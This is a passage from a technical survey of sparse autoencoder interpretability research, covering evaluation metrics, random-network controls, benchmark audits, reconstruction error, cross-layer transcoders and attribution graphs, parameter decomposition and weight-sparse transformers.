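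Their results also count against using explained variance to choose between designs. Matryoshka autoencoders recovered features best but reconstructed poorly. Matching pursuit, a design that picks latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before picking the next, gave the best reconstructions but recovered features poorly. When the researchers squeezed the same features into fewer dimensions, matching pursuit's explained variance rose while its recovery got worse, apparently because it was exploiting accidental overlaps between features.

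The ranking of designs is not settled, though. When Korznikov and colleagues trained their four designs on the same benchmark, Matryoshka came last. The latent closest to each true feature had an average similarity to it of 0.31–0.38 for Matryoshka and 0.64–0.83 for TopK, depending on L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test TopK, and the two teams used different settings and measures of recovery.

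A latent can also detect a feature correctly but have the wrong direction. In the comments on *letting claude do autonomous research to improve saes*, a post about autoencoders for synthetic data, one reader noticed that the latents fired at almost exactly the right times but their directions were clearly off. Hedging could explain this, since these dictionaries also had fewer latents than there were features. Interpretability scores and sparse probing depend only on when a latent fires, so they would miss the error.

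### Board games and labelled dictionaries

Artificial vectors leave out whatever is peculiar to trained networks. Researchers can instead study a network trained on a board game, where they know the position of every piece. Karvonen and colleagues did this for chess and Othello. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that their autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from one with random weights. It also warns that language may be different. Most concepts in language are rare, so even a random network receives sparse input, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare.

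Researchers can also build a dictionary from labels and compare learned dictionaries against it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) did this in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, for the task in which a model reads about Alice and Bob and has to continue with the right name. Board positions and labelled dictionaries both cover only properties that researchers thought to list, so a latent that matches none of them could be an artifact or represent something nobody labelled.

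### Autoencoders with random parts

For a language model, there is no answer key, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with deliberately handicapped ones. They trained all of them on 500 million tokens of activation vectors from the middle of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents each. The handicaps were as follows:

- **Frozen decoder:** the directions that latents write stay at their random starting values.
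- **Softly frozen decoder:** those directions can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with where they started.
- **Frozen encoder:** the directions that latents detect stay random, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.

If the standard scores measured how well an autoencoder had learned the model's features, full training should have produced clearly better scores. The table gives the averages over three runs for BatchTopK at an L0 of 160.

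| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Softly frozen decoder | 79% | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 57% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 48% | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The best handicapped version also came close on interpretability, with 0.87 against 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues say their controls match fully trained autoencoders, but stress that this is a criticism of the scores and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

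"Match" is a little strong, because the summary uses the best control for each score and no single control did as well as full training on all of them. The frozen decoder was close to full training on probing but much worse on editing. The softly frozen decoder did as well as full training on editing but worse on probing. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Each version had only three runs, so the remaining comparisons are weak evidence of no difference.

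We can learn even less from the editing results for the later Gemma layer and for Llama. Almost every version, trained or handicapped, scored between 0.48 and 0.53. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, so the scores were close because none of the versions edited well.

Even so, the gaps are small. Random guessing scores 0.5 on probing, so the frozen decoder kept about 87% of the trained autoencoder's advantage over guessing when the probe used one latent, and about 85% when it used five. A probing accuracy of 0.69 therefore doesn't show that a dictionary has found the model's features, since random decoder directions can achieve the same score.

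### What the frozen versions can still learn

The controls are only partly random. Interpretability and probing scores depend on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines, and the encoder still learns when the decoder is frozen. Freezing the decoder therefore can't test whether an autoencoder needs to learn what to detect. Freezing the encoder does test this, and that control did much worse on interpretability, with only about 30% of BatchTopK latents scoring above 0.7. It still reached 0.64 on probing, partly because sparse probing uses the best of 73,728 latents for each concept, and some will fit by chance.

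The softly frozen decoder has a further freedom. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature direction lying within reach of any of the 73,728 latents is below one in $10^{315}$. This rules out an exact match with a feature in an arbitrary direction, but not a partial one. Suppose a latent starts in direction $w_0$ and the feature has a perpendicular direction $f$. The latent can move to

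$$w = 0.8\,w_0 + 0.6\,f$$

which has length 1, stays within the limit and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. That isn't far below the 0.7 that researchers accept as a match between two dictionaries. Several latents that lean towards the same feature could also write it together while their random parts largely cancel, and RAVEL's mask can copy as many latents as it needs.

Partial learning probably isn't the whole explanation. When the team raised the limit to 0.95, the greatest possible similarity with a perpendicular feature fell to 0.31, but the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68. With directions drawn at random in the same way but kept fixed, the score was 0.56. So some movement of the directions improves editing, but they don't have to get close to individual features. That is a weakness if the score is supposed to show that each latent corresponds to one feature.

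Korznikov and colleagues also suspect that ordinary training is "lazy", meaning it makes small adjustments to random directions and never finds new ones. After 5% of training in one run, most writing directions had barely moved, yet explained variance had already reached 80%, close to its final 86%.

Agreement between random seeds is evidence against the strong version of this idea. If two latents in different runs started in unrelated directions and each moved towards the same feature, as in the formula above, their similarity would be only $0.6\times0.6=0.36$. But in the seed experiments on Pythia and GPT-2, many latents matched across runs at 0.7 or more, so those latents must have moved much further.

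Explained variance can also level off too early to be a guide, as it did in the Gemma 2 2B experiments with different amounts of data. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports that, for a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic, reconstruction stopped improving by the 20th pass through the data, but the similarity between dictionaries from different seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 passes. It ended at 0.73, about 2.4 times what random dictionaries would give. If large models behave similarly, the early snapshot from Korznikov and colleagues shows a dictionary that has hardly started to settle, and people who stop training when reconstruction levels off may be using dictionaries that are still close to random.

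### Autoencoders for random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues randomised the language model instead of handicapping the autoencoder. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced every weight with random noise with the same mean and variance as the original weights. In another, they kept the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the model) and randomised the rest. They also used the models before any training. A final control kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

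They trained TopK autoencoders on all these versions and scored 100 latents from each. To test a latent's description, they marked tokens in a passage and asked a language model whether the marks matched the description. The randomised models often scored close to the trained model, especially at larger sizes, while the control with changing token vectors scored near chance. The randomised models' explained variance was also much closer to the trained model's than to the control's.

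This happens because random networks preserve structure that is already in the text. Suppose the input is a sparse combination of directions, $x=Dz$, where $z$ lists the strengths. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx=(WD)\,z$$

The directions differ, but the strengths are the same and just as sparse. Real networks also contain activation functions, but Heap and colleagues found that an autoencoder could still rebuild the outputs of small random networks with ReLUs from few latents. The networks may also have made those outputs sparser.

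In a transformer, the word "papers" enters as nearly the same vector each time, and random weights turn that vector into a fairly consistent pattern at later layers. One latent from an untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model fired on "papers" whether it meant sandpaper, essays or a car's registration documents. Such a latent is easy to describe and matches a real pattern in the activation vectors, but it isn't evidence that the model has learned anything.

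Many researchers thought the scoring was at fault. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter pointed out that the sampled latents from random networks each fired on a single token, which makes them the easiest kind to describe. Another was willing to bet that latents from random networks would be much worse than those from real models. Commenters also recalled that Anthropic's one-layer study had tried random weights and found little beyond single-token latents.

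The data from Heap and colleagues largely support this reply. They measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things, but stayed low in the randomised models. Only the trained models had latents that both fired on many different tokens and had accurate descriptions. The researchers explicitly don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

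Their experiment therefore doesn't refute premise 4, but it removes a common argument for it. A high average interpretability score can come mostly from latents for single tokens. A better comparison would exclude those latents and count how many well-described ones remain in each kind of network.

### An audit of SAEBench

Researchers also use the scores to decide which of two autoencoders is better. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested whether six SAEBench quality scores are good enough for this. He computed each score repeatedly on the same dictionary, tracked the scores through training, and compared some of them with the correct answer on artificial data.

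Two scores failed badly. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has learned the wrong thing, such as recognising doctors by their gender. Researchers switch off the latents most associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation uses several related classes, such as professions. Researchers switch off the latents that matter most for one class and check whether its classifier loses more accuracy than the others.

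Scores for spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation both fell during training when the tests switched off 500 latents, which would imply that training makes an autoencoder worse. On artificial data, Chanin scored 35 trained autoencoders and a perfect one, whose directions and activations were exactly right for the features it covered. On spurious correlation removal at its usual setting, 11 of the trained autoencoders scored higher than the perfect one. Targeted probe perturbation scores at the usual setting barely correlated with how closely an autoencoder's directions matched the true ones. Chanin advises people to stop using both metrics.

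If a perfect dictionary can score badly on a metric, a bad score on that metric is not evidence against a real dictionary. Some poor results in the literature may therefore be as uninformative as some good ones.

The other scores did better but have limits. Sparse probing tracked the true quality of the directions reasonably well, with correlations mostly between 0.5 and 0.9. But with 16 latents, the test was so easy that it could not separate good dictionaries from mediocre ones. Nearly every trained autoencoder scored above 0.99 at detecting single features, while the average similarity of their directions to the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin could not check interpretability scoring and RAVEL against a known answer because they need real text or a real model.

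Small differences in score can also be due to chance. When Chanin repeated single-latent probing on one Gemma Scope dictionary, the results varied enough that two single scores would have to differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be trustworthy. The gap between the fully trained autoencoder and the frozen decoder was 0.03. Korznikov and colleagues averaged three runs, which helps, but this version of sparse probing is still imprecise for the comparison. A newer version with 113 datasets instead of 5 was the most reliable score in the audit, where a difference of only about 0.004 was enough.

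Even that version was poor at separating similar designs. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka autoencoder with three seeds each and compared them on 34 measures. Only seven measures reliably detected a difference between the variants, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several others, a different variant scored best for each seed. Researchers who try to improve autoencoders through many small changes, as advocates of better engineering propose, may therefore be unable to tell which changes help.

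### Dead salmon and proper controls

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) puts these problems in a wider context. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found "active" spots in the salmon's brain because it tested a huge number of spots without correcting for the number of tests.

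The paper argues that interpretability research needs the same discipline. A finding should come with a measure of uncertainty and a comparison with a system that lacks the supposed mechanism. That system could be a network with random weights, a network with one scrambled block, or a half-trained checkpoint. Each tests something different. For example, scrambling only the later layers can show whether a latent depends on anything beyond the early ones. Such controls can take little compute. Twenty random versions are enough for a test at the usual 5% level, since the smallest possible p-value is then $1/21\approx0.048$.

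The salmon is an imperfect analogy for sparse autoencoders. The activity in the fish was noise, and a statistical correction removes it. The single-token latents in a random transformer are real and would survive any such correction, but they aren't evidence of something the model learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recognises this difference and identifies a deeper problem, which is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well. Better statistics can reveal this problem, but they can't show which explanation is right.

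The paper exempts exploratory work, which generates hypotheses to test later. The exemption covers the modest claim that a dictionary is a search tool, but not the claim that latents are the model's true units. If someone uses a latent to find a suspicious pattern and then confirms that pattern another way, it matters little that a random dictionary would have had a similar average score.

How clearly trained latents beat random ones depends on the test. *SAE-Audit* (November 2026) used latents to help predict the outcomes of clinical trials, such as whether a trial would be completed. A classifier built on the trained dictionary was only 1.8 percentage points more accurate than one built on a random dictionary, and the margin of error included zero. *SAE-Audit* also picked the single best latent for each attribute of a trial, using half of the trials, and tested it on the other half. On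 a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, trained latents scored 0.18 higher than random directions, which scored 0.22, and this gap was far too large to be chance.

Both results make sense. A classifier that can combine many random directions can reconstruct most of the information it needs, so we can learn little about any one direction from its accuracy. Testing single latents on fresh data prevents this. That test is also more relevant to premise 4, which is about individual directions. However, a latent that detects a concept better than chance may still be far from the direction the model uses.

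## Does a dictionary describe the model's computation?

Premise 5 is that the model computes with the recovered latents. A latent can have a clear meaning, reappear with every seed and outperform any random direction without affecting what the model does next. A simple test is to run the model on some text, replace the activation vector at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction, and run the later layers on the result. If the reconstruction preserves everything those layers use, the model should predict the next token as well as before.

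### What a reconstruction costs

In practice the predictions get worse, but how much worse they look depends on the scale. Researchers measure predictions by the loss, which is lower when the model gives the correct token a higher probability. Papers often report "loss recovered", which compares the damage with what happens when the whole layer is set to zero:

$$\text{loss recovered}=\frac{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{model}}}$$

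*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of forum notes, argues that this score is misleading because zeroing the residual stream halfway through a model destroys the model, so almost anything looks good by comparison. In an example from the replies, a model has a loss of 2, the autoencoder raises it to 3, and zeroing raises it to 13. Zeroing adds 11 points of loss and the autoencoder adds only 1, so loss recovered is 10/11, or 91%, although a model with a loss of 3 is far worse than one with a loss of 2.

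Bushnaq, a researcher at Goodfire, prefers to ask how much training compute a model would need to reach the damaged loss. Loss falls with compute $C$ roughly as $L=E+A\,C^{-\alpha}$, where $E$ is the part that no amount of training removes. The damaged model is therefore worth this share of the original's compute:

$$\left(\frac{L_{\text{model}}-E}{L_{\text{SAE}}-E}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

$E=1.7$ and $\alpha=0.15$ are plausible values for a large language model. With these values and the other numbers from the example, if the autoencoder raises the loss from 2 to 2.1, loss recovered is 99%, but the model performs only as well as one trained with 15% of the compute. If the loss rises to 3, that share falls below 0.01%.

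Small changes in loss can matter a lot because a model learns to predict easy tokens early in training, and most of the later compute goes into small gains on hard ones. Bushnaq suggests that GPT-4 could lose 95% of its circuits and still get many of the most common predictions roughly right.

When Gao and colleagues inserted their autoencoder with 16 million latents at one layer of GPT-4, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. This was the best result Bushnaq knew of, and Bushnaq guessed that most other autoencoders would score between 1% and 10% on this measure, or worse. Following a computation from layer to layer requires dictionaries at several layers at once, which can degrade the model's predictions further.

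Those figures are from the method's early years, and newer ones are scarce because few researchers have the loss curve that the conversion requires. When Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues published *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* in May 2026, the GPT-4 result was still the only one they could find for comparison.

Explained variance can't replace a direct measurement of the damage to the model's predictions. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a personal research log, reports that explained variance can improve as the language model gets larger while the damage to predictions gets worse. The log attributes this to changes in the variance of the activation vectors. Suppose one direction accounts for 900 of 1,000 units of variance and is easy to reconstruct. A dictionary that captures it fully but misses half of everything else still explains 95% of the variance. The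 log limits the finding to the middle layers of the models tested and doesn't present it as a general law.

A large loss of compute doesn't prove that a dictionary's latents are wrong, because a correct but incomplete list of features would also damage the model. Perfect reconstruction wouldn't prove them right either, since the raw entries of the activation vector reconstruct it perfectly without explaining anything. But the figures show that the dictionary misses a large part of what the model uses.

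### The structured remainder

Researchers call the part that an autoencoder misses "dark matter". If it consisted only of features too rare for the dictionary, larger dictionaries should eventually remove it. The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted for GPT-4 suggests otherwise. It gives the reconstruction error, as a share of the variance, as

$$0.09+0.056\,C^{-0.084}$$

where $C$ is the autoencoder's training compute as a fraction of GPT-4's. An autoencoder that took as much compute as GPT-4 itself would still have an error of about 15%, and 9% would remain at any size. This extrapolates far beyond the dictionaries they trained, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

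In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024) studied the error, which is the part of the activation vector that an autoencoder fails to reconstruct. A linear function of the activation vector could predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of the variation in its length. Larger autoencoders also mostly failed on the same tokens as smaller ones. Both results would be unlikely if the error were random noise.

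Some of the predictable half may arise simply because the autoencoder makes activations too small. If it makes every activation a tenth too small, the error is exactly a tenth of the vector, apart from any constant, and a linear function predicts it perfectly. The other half is harder to explain. It seemed to contain fewer features that a larger dictionary might learn, yet leaving it out harmed the model's predictions about as much as its size would suggest, so the later layers were using something in it.

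### Features of the activations or of the model?

In *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (January 2025), Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq argue that even a dictionary that reconstructs the activations perfectly could split them into the wrong parts.

1. Activation vectors contain structure from the data that the model never uses.
2. A method that sees only the activation vectors at one layer can't tell this structure from the structure the model does use.
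3. Its latents may therefore be "features of the activations" instead of "features of the model".

A dictionary can find structure in a model's activations that the model doesn't use. Suppose a model receives two numbers that always lie on a complicated curve in the data, but it handles each number separately. Its activation vectors will still trace a curve, and a dictionary will find it. The autoencoders trained on random transformers are a real example, since they found patterns in networks that had learned nothing.

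An autoencoder may divide a structure differently from the model, even when the model uses that structure. Chughtai and Bushnaq imagine a curve that an autoencoder divides into 500 short segments. The model might divide the same curve into 100, with long segments where precision doesn't matter and very short ones where it does. We can only learn where precision matters by looking at what later layers do with the vector.

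Their other example concerns by-products of computation. Suppose a weighted sum of ten neurons approximates $x^2$, where each neuron computes the ReLU of a multiple of $x$ plus a constant. As $x$ varies, the activations trace a curve in ten-dimensional space, which an autoencoder might divide into pieces such as "$x$ is around 3". But the next matrix uses only the weighted sum, so only one direction in that space matters to the rest of the model. That direction is visible in the weights but not in the activation vectors. In a real MLP block, thousands of such groups of neurons could overlap, and many of the resulting latents might look interpretable anyway.

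Several readers said that researchers can check a latent by changing it and watching the output. This catches latents with no effect, but a direction that is only close to one the model uses will also have an effect. Another reader thought it doesn't matter if the model uses "red" and "square" while the dictionary has "red square", because the point is to translate the model's states into human terms. One author answered that the same defence would work for the raw entries of the activation vector, which also contain the same information in another form. The reader replied that people can understand latents but not raw entries.

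That exchange is consistent with the modest claim that a dictionary is one good description among several, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that latents are the model's true units. Chughtai and Bushnaq concede that they have no conclusive argument, which is why the title includes "may be".

Bushnaq has since gone further and questioned whether a model's features need to form a dictionary at all. Imagine 1,000 animals stored in a 50-dimensional space whose dimensions are attributes such as size and furriness. Some circuits read the direction for "elephant" to recall facts about elephants. Others read "size", which also applies to houses and economies. If $f_i$ are the animal directions and $g_j$ the attribute directions, the activation vector is

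$$h=\sum_{i=1}^{1000}c_i f_i=\sum_{j=1}^{50}b_j g_j$$

The animals alone add up to $h$, and so do the attributes, so a dictionary that used both sets at full strength would reconstruct $2h$. Halving all the strengths would correct the total, but then no latent would have the value that the model's circuits use. If the dictionary contains only the animals, a circuit that uses "size" seems to depend on a thousand latents, and if it contains only the attributes, a circuit for elephants seems to depend on fifty.

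One commenter objected that the attributes are then the real units, because this space can't distinguish an elephant from a rabbit with identical attributes. Bushnaq replied that the circuits for elephants would still look hopelessly tangled when described in terms of attributes. The example is a thought experiment, and no one has shown that language models store animals this way, but it shows that premises 1 and 2 could both be true without any dictionary matching the computation.

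### Learning a step instead of a state

Defenders can answer much of this by training a dictionary on the computation itself. A transcoder does this for one MLP block, so its latents at least have to help produce what the block produces. Anthropic's cross-layer transcoder extends this to all the blocks together. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues define its latent activations $a^{\ell}$ at layer $\ell$, and its estimate $\hat y^{\ell}$ of that layer's MLP output, as

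$$a^{\ell}=\mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,h^{\ell}),\qquad \hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'\le\ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

A latent reads the residual stream $h^{\ell}$ at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If a model strengthens the same signal over several layers, one latent can represent the whole process, which makes explanations shorter.

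The researchers then built a replacement model, in which the transcoder replaces all the MLP blocks. For an 18-layer model and a transcoder with 10 million latents, the replacement's most likely token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. The researchers had deliberately made the test hard by using only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The mismatches arose partly because errors in early layers feed into later ones.

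To study a single prompt, researchers use a local replacement model. It adds back whatever the transcoder missed at each layer and token, as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. It also freezes the attention patterns (how much each token draws on the others) and the rescaling factors at their values from the original run. The local model then reproduces the original's output exactly, but only because the researchers inserted the missing parts, so the match is no evidence that the latents are right.

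Freezing these parts makes the effect of one latent on another linear. If latent $s$ has activation $a_s$, and $w_{s\to t}$ is the total weight of all direct paths from $s$ to latent $t$, then $s$ contributes $a_s w_{s\to t}$ to the input of $t$. In an attribution graph, each of these contributions is an arrow. The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of arrows, so the researchers keep only the latents that most influence the answer. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the explained behaviour.

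### From Dallas to Austin

The best-known graph comes from a companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised the answer, or it could first identify the state as Texas.

In the graph, latents for Dallas activate a group of latents for Texas. Latents for the word "capital" activate another group that makes the model more likely to name a capital. Both groups feed into latents that make "Austin" a more likely output. A weaker path also runs directly from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two steps.

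The researchers tested this reading in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas latents weakened the Texas group but hardly affected the group for naming a capital, and the model gave the capitals of other states. Suppressing the group for naming a capital left the Texas group active, and the model continued with something other than a capital. They also replaced the Texas latents with latents from prompts about other places. The model answered "Sacramento" with the California latents and "Constantinople" with the Byzantine Empire latents, though some places that aren't US states needed a stronger intervention.

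These tests are good evidence that the model represents the state on the way to its answer, but weaker evidence for the individual latents. Ameisen and colleagues say they usually change several latents at once, try different layers and report the layer with the largest effect. Arora's team later found the same steps using neurons, so the two-step account doesn't depend on transcoder latents being the model's units.

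Not every graph is this clear. Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a set of notes on the method, reports satisfying results on about 25% of prompts. One reason for the failures is that the method freezes attention patterns, so the graphs don't explain how those patterns form. In a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", the graph shows that the model answers "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not how the model found the right earlier word, which happens in the attention pattern. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows that the model chose the option marked as correct, but not how it recognised 1945 as correct.

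Error nodes can also hide an entire mechanism. When the researchers gave the model a request for malware in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what made the model refuse. This is a problem for safety work, because unusual inputs are the ones people most want to understand.

### How faithful are the graphs?

A transcoder could match a block's outputs on the data while computing a different function. Suppose the block computes $x^2$ but its inputs are only ever 0 or 1. A transcoder that computes $x$ makes no errors on these inputs, but at $x=2$ it would output 2 instead of 4. It also responds wrongly to small changes in the input, since at $x=1$ the slope of $x^2$ is 2 and the slope of $x$ is 1.

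Ameisen and colleagues therefore tested how well graphs predict the effects of interventions. When they switched off a latent, the changes in other latents had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influences in the graph. They also made the same changes to the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The disagreement grew quickly over further layers, and larger dictionaries did not fix it.

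A prompt about Copenhagen pointed to one likely cause. Ordinary transcoders, one per layer, showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents strengthening each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder skipped these steps and wrote the final result directly. If the original model does go through these steps, the shorter explanation is easier to read but less accurate.

Later checks of replacement models have given very different figures. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters chose the same next token as the original 98.7% of the time, on 50 prompts for each stage of its memory tasks. The study concludes that a poor transcoder was not the reason it found no circuit for one of the stages at that size. That conclusion is too strong, because prompts with easy next tokens would also give a high score, and a replacement can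 produce the right token through the wrong mechanism.

In an image classifier, *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found little loss when transcoders replaced only late layers. Accuracy fell when they replaced every layer for every part of the image, and cross-layer transcoders did about as well as ordinary ones. *DifFRACT* (2026) had more success with image generators, where transcoders could replace the original blocks from end to end. It also used graphs to choose which latents to edit when a model kept giving an object its usual colour. These edits corrected the colour more often, and destroyed the object less often, than edits to latents chosen only because they fired together. The graph-based edits still destroyed a third of the objects in one of the generators.

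Circuits built from sparse autoencoders have similar gaps. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes work by Marks and colleagues on Pythia-70M, in which about 100 latents accounted for most of the model's performance on subject-verb agreement, but the circuits the team interpreted were smaller and had a faithfulness of 0.21, where 1 would mean full performance.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes one proposed remedy, penalising a transcoder when its derivatives differ from the model's. This would expose the mistake in the $x^2$ example at once, but it wouldn't settle which latents are right. Chughtai and Bushnaq think transcoders are a step in the right direction but share some problems with ordinary autoencoders. One reader gave the example of an MLP that only rotates a curve. A transcoder would divide the curve into segments and rotate each one,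 although the model has no such segments.

Premise 5 therefore has good support for particular steps on particular prompts, but little as a claim about a whole model, because replacing all the MLP blocks changes many predictions and the graphs leave out how attention works.

### Decomposing the weights

Some of the researchers behind these criticisms now decompose the model's weights instead of its activation vectors. The weights determine everything the model computes, so structure that exists only in the text should not appear in them. These researchers generally aim to split the weights into parts that add up to the original weights. Each part should be as simple as possible, and any one input should require as few parts as possible.

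The earliest version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, used gradients to estimate which parts of the model were needed to process an input. It recovered known mechanisms in toy models, but every part was as large as the whole model. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) call it impractical because it requires too much computation and is sensitive to settings. Their replacement uses much smaller parts and trains a second network to predict which ones are needed for an input, then checks the predictions by turning the other parts down by random amounts. They also tested their method mainly on toy models, and another team applied it to a single layer of GPT-2.

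*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* introduced a third version, adversarial parameter decomposition or VPD, and applied it to a whole language model. The model is small, with four layers and 67 million parameters. VPD writes each weight matrix as

$$W\approx\sum_c U_c V_c^{\top}$$

so that each part reads one direction, $V_c$, and writes one direction, $U_c$. There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. A small correction makes the sum exact.

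Training rewards using few parts, but it must be possible to remove the parts marked as unneeded in any combination without spoiling the output. Suppose two parts write equal and opposite vectors. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that only removed them together would mark both as unneeded, even though removing either one alone would spoil the output. VPD therefore searches for the most harmful combination of removals and trains the decomposition to withstand it.

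The result has about 10,000 parts in use, of which 205 are needed on an average token. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how well the model predicts text with different parts switched on.

| Parts switched on | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without the correction | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Needed parts, and random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 26.9% |
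| Needed parts only | 2.94 | 11.8% |

The last figure is close to the 10% for GPT-4, but VPD decomposes almost the entire model, while the GPT-4 autoencoder replaced one layer. The comparison is also loose because VPD's model is tiny and GPT-4 was among the largest of its time. On the same small model, VPD degraded performance less than transcoders did with the same number of active parts. That advantage disappeared when the researchers trained both on the same objective, though VPD was less sensitive to the choice of objective.

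VPD also seems to avoid feature splitting. The number of parts in use stayed at about 6,500–7,000 (by a slightly stricter count) when the number allowed ranged from half to four times the usual. With transcoders, the number in use grew almost in proportion to the dictionary's size. VPD works on attention as well, and found parts there that are spread across several attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention block.

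Its most important result for premise 5 may be that small circuits can mislead. Given "The princess lost", the model assigns "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers found six parts that raise this to 0.895 when all the others are off. The six suggest a simple explanation, in which some carry the information that the princess is female and others detect a verb that a pronoun could follow. But when an adversary chose which of the other parts to turn back on, the probability fell below 0.0005. A circuit with 150 parts withstood the adversary much better, though the probability still dropped to 0.443.

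The six parts are enough to produce the answer, but they leave out everything that normally suppresses competing answers. Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem affects much of the literature on circuits, where researchers usually remove the other units all at once or replace them with averages. If so, many short explanations built from latents or neurons are incomplete in a way the usual tests can't detect.

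VPD has trouble meeting its own standard. After a 20-step search for harmful removals, the divergence from the original model's predictions is 0.83. After 320 steps it is 40.2, while setting all the weight matrices to zero gives 67.2. The researchers don't want complete robustness, because an adversary can exploit harmless noise in unused parts, but they can't say how much robustness is enough. Some parts also do two unrelated jobs. In a forum discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one participant says the method would have difficulty separating circuits that are all active on every token.

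Like dictionary learning, parameter decomposition assumes that a model consists of many simple parts, that only a few matter on each input, and that a part can read and write single directions. It drops the assumption that activation vectors are sparse sums of feature directions. In Bushnaq's example, one part could read "elephant" and another "size", with no need to choose between them. But the parts interact through the model's activation functions. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have traced how much parts influence one another but haven't yet explained the computation that combines them.

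### Training with sparse weights

OpenAI researchers have tried to avoid the decomposition by training models that are easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) train transformers to predict text as usual, but keep only the largest weights after each training step and set the others to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections.

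The researchers then looked for the smallest circuits, or sets of units, that could do simple tasks with Python code. At a similar loss, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models. For example, one circuit closes a quotation with the right mark. A neuron detects that a quotation has opened, another distinguishes single from double marks, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the text. They could follow this circuit weight by weight, without a dictionary.

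This approach also assumes that sparsity makes a network understandable, but it applies sparsity to connections as well as activations. It doesn't need to assume anything about feature directions, because its units are the model's own neurons and channels. Like most circuit research, it tests a circuit by replacing everything outside it with averages, so the warning about small circuits in the VPD work may apply here too.

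The researchers estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary ones of similar ability, and they had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A readable small model also doesn't show how an existing large one works. To connect the two, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps that translate the activation vectors of each into those of the other. Their results with this method are preliminary. The maps also have to reconstruct activation vectors, which reintroduces reconstruction error.

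## Steering and classification compared with simpler methods

A dictionary can miss much of a model's computation and still be useful. Premise 6 is that knowing the latents should let people do things they otherwise could not. This is easiest to test when people already have a concept in mind, such as harmful requests or baseball, and want to detect it in the model's activation vectors or make the model write about it.

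A fair comparison tests every method on the same target and the same examples, and includes simple baselines that need no dictionary. The simplest is prompting, or asking the model for the concept in words. A difference of means takes the average activation vector for examples with the concept, subtracts the average for examples without it, and uses the result as a direction. The other usual baselines are a linear probe and a small fine-tune, which changes the model itself. Researchers also need to choose each method's settings on different data from the final test, because otherwise a method with more settings has more chances to score well by luck.

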